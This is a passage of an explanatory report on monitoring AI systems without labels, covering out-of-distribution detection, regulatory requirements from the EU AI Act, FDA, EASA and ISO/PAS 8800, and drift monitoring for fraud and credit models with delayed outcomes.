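Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give monitors much the same role in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. They call the tested scope the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the designers make their safety claims. Those claims may not hold outside it. A detector's alarm can trigger a handover to a human or a safe fallback, or prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

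A model can meet inputs it can't handle both outside and inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign from adequate images because of how engineers trained the model. A check on the car's location would catch only the Chinese sign. A comparison with the training images might also catch the rare sign, but it could miss the sign the model failed to learn, since that sign may resemble those images.

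The review also finds that, before deployment, detectors can reveal gaps in the training data and their results can form part of the criteria for releasing the software. Hodge and colleagues recommend giving developers a measurable target, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 films are outside the domain, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 510 films, and about 500 of those would be false alarms. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. For safety-critical uses, they consider a low rate of missed cases more important than a high AUC.

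They also criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as "safe" and "out of distribution" as "unsafe". One of their examples is a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should also work under black ceilings, since the colour is irrelevant to the task, but a neural network often becomes highly uncertain there. Conversely, a detector can miss an unfamiliar object that has the same texture or shape as a familiar one.

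Label-free evidence is also limited because most research measures how unusual inputs affect the model, not the car or robot that contains it. Results depend heavily on which unusual inputs researchers test. Very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report its worst-case running time, which matters if a car has to brake. When a detector uses a large pre-trained model, the supposedly new test inputs may have been in the pre-training data.

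Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, work through an example for automated valet parking. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian. They trace the possible causes of a collision to conditions that sensors can measure, such as rain, fog, light and speed, and set limits for each. A probabilistic model combines the current conditions with evidence about the training data and the detector's tests to produce an estimate of safety and a measure of its uncertainty.

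The estimate can be no better than the limits, and some of the limits are doubtful. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine them by fitting decision trees to simulated drives. As printed, two of the resulting rules contradict each other on whether a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is inside the domain. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules put visibility of up to about 2.6 km inside the domain but better visibility outside it. Someone has to check such boundaries against common sense before a safety case relies on them.

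*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the conditions into a contract for each learned component. The contract lists assumptions, such as sensor quality and weather, and specifies the properties that the outputs should have if those assumptions hold, but it does not guarantee them. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status, and a simpler, verified controller can take over. In the hospital, the equivalent would be to send the film to a radiologist without the network's answer.

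### What the regulatory texts require

The main regulatory texts make a similar division. Developers show accuracy by testing before release, and the provisions on monitoring after release are broad enough to include label-free signals.

The EU AI Act (2024) is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum accuracy, but the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. A provider needs labels to measure the accuracy it declares, although neither article mentions them. Article 72 leaves the choice of monitoring data fairly open, so a provider could include a drift test, but the test alone could not show that the declared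 accuracy still holds.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The credit scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which in the 2024 text included medical devices.

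The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends testing a device on data independent of the training data, comparing its outputs with a reference standard (in effect, labels), and reporting results for relevant groups of patients. It also recommends planning how to monitor performance after release, including changes in patients or inputs that could affect it. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, though the agency can impose binding conditions on particular devices. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure these devices' real-world performance and detect drift, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

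The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to the safety case above in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, demonstrate performance on separate test data, and design the system to check that its inputs stay within the domain. For a classifier, the input check doesn't require labels, unlike the performance test. The paper is non-binding guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07.

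ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers the safety argument, data, testing, and measures during operation. It sets no general accuracy figure, so manufacturers derive their own requirements from the vehicle's hazards. To test a pedestrian detector against such a requirement, they need footage with the pedestrians marked.

### Loans and payments with late outcomes

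A hospital can pay an expert to label a medical image today, but a bank must wait 12 to 36 months for credit outcomes and 30 to 180 days for fraud outcomes. Two April 2026 preprints by Solozobov examine what a bank can monitor in the meantime. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* covers card fraud, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* covers credit. Because Solozobov is the sole author of both, the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

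The fraud paper describes seven kinds of substitute evidence:

| Substitute evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's scores | Changes in inputs that affect the output | Fraud that receives ordinary scores |
| Shift in the inputs | New kinds of customer or payment | New fraud that looks like normal business |
| Model uncertainty | Unfamiliar cases | Confident errors |
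| Disagreement between models | Cases that the models treat differently | Errors they share |
| Complaints and manual reviews | Harm that has reached customers or staff | Recent harm; policy or staffing changes also affect it |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Some real changes in performance | Changes in who reports fraud, and how quickly |
| Approximate labels from rules or outside alerts | Likely errors | Fraud designed to avoid those rules |

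The last three can contain information about outcomes, so they aren't always label-free, but that information also gives them some chance of detecting a change in the correct answers. The paper also rates disagreement between models "moderate" for this purpose. That seems too generous, because if the inputs stay the same, disagreement can't reveal such a change unless one of the models has learned from newer labels.

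The experiment covered only the first three kinds. It used 590,540 online transactions over 182 days and a simple model trained on the first month. Adding noise to three input features changed the monitor's combined score in all five later months, but changing only the labels never did. In the last month, relabelling fraud as legitimate cut the fraud rate from 3.4% to 0.2% and the model's F1 score from 0.142 to 0.008, yet the monitors' readings did not change.

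The 100% detection rate for noise depends on a comparison that a bank can't make. Noise counted as detected when the score was more than 0.05 below its value on the same data without noise, and a bank has only one version of its data.

The credit study shows why this matters. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and ran it unchanged on 1.37 million loans in total, up to 2018. Two of the four monitors used the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in banking. It sorts values into bands and adds up, over all bands,

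(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If two bands change from half each to 75% and 25%, the PSI is 0.27, just above the study's alarm threshold of 0.25. The other two monitors measured the model's uncertainty and the shift in its confidence. These are the readings for 2013:

| Change to the 2013 loans | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Uncertainty | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
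| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in three inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| The same noise, 20% of labels flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| 25% of labels flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

The noise barely changed the PSI of the inputs and made the readings of the last two monitors look slightly better. Flipping labels changed nothing. All four rows had the highest alert level, "critical", which the undisturbed data had already reached in 2011. Solozobov says the combined alert allows a graduated response, but the alert went straight from "low" in 2010 to "critical" in 2011.

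Borrowers and lending standards changed a great deal over those years, so an alarm was reasonable. Solozobov calls the ten-year run without retraining a stress test. But the results don't include the model's accuracy in each year, so they can't show whether a "critical" alarm meant worse decisions.

### How evidence ages while labels are missing

The fraud paper also tries to measure how quickly old evidence loses its value. Its score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

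score = gate × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

Completeness is the share of decisions with known outcomes. Freshness starts at 1 and falls by about 2% a day. Reliability is the model's F1 score, and representativeness is high when the inputs resemble the training data. The gate lowers the total when completeness or reliability is below a set minimum. A score below 0.5 counts as insufficient.

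With no artificial change to the data, the score fell from 0.52 after 30 days to 0.41 after 60 and 0.17 after 150. Much of this fall comes from the formula, which lowers freshness by 2% a day. That rate is an assumption, not a measurement of how fast fraud evidence becomes outdated. If freshness fell by 0.5% a day instead, the score after 60 days would be 0.54, still above the limit.

The paper suggests checking some outcomes at least every 30 days, because ageing of the evidence alone lowers the score below 0.8 within about that time. But in the paper's simulation, its formula gives a score of only about 0.66 on the first day, when the evidence is fresh, because the model is weak. The paper describes the 30-day interval as a hypothesis that needs testing in other fields.

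A bank could express the ageing in units that are easier to interpret. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of loans made two years ago, whose outcomes are now known, and the mix of applicants hasn't changed. If the bank assumes the correct answer changes for at most 0.25% of cases a month, the error on today's loans is at most 16%. The 0.25% is still a judgement, but a credit officer can dispute it directly. Monitors can help check the mix of applicants, which is the same role they have on line 4 of the hospital's safety case.

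### Is an imperfect monitor better than none?

The case for these monitors is strongest where outcomes take a long time to appear. A bank that waits two years to see which loans default could lend to a new kind of borrower throughout that time without noticing. An input monitor could reveal the change within weeks. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, US bank supervisors called for early-warning measures soon after a model's introduction. These measures were to supplement the later comparison with actual outcomes, not replace it.

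The argument against label-free monitors is that people may mistake an absence of alerts for proof that nothing is wrong. Solozobov warns that claims of comprehensive coverage create false assurance, which "may be worse than acknowledged uncertainty". The danger is greatest if managers respond to the absence of alerts by cancelling other checks that could reveal a problem.

Which view is right depends largely on whether monitoring makes those checks less frequent. Suppose the hospital labels a sample every three months, and each sample reveals any harmful change since the last one. If changes start at random times, the average delay before discovery is 1.5 months. Adding a monitor that immediately catches half the changes reduces the average to 0.75 months. But if the hospital trusts the monitor enough to label only once a year, the average delay rises to 3 months, twice what it was without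 a monitor.

The dashboard's wording can make this mistake less likely. Instead of a green light, the hospital's screen could display: "No change detected in patients, scanners or image quality since March, when the network was wrong on 40 of 400 films. Guidelines last checked in August."
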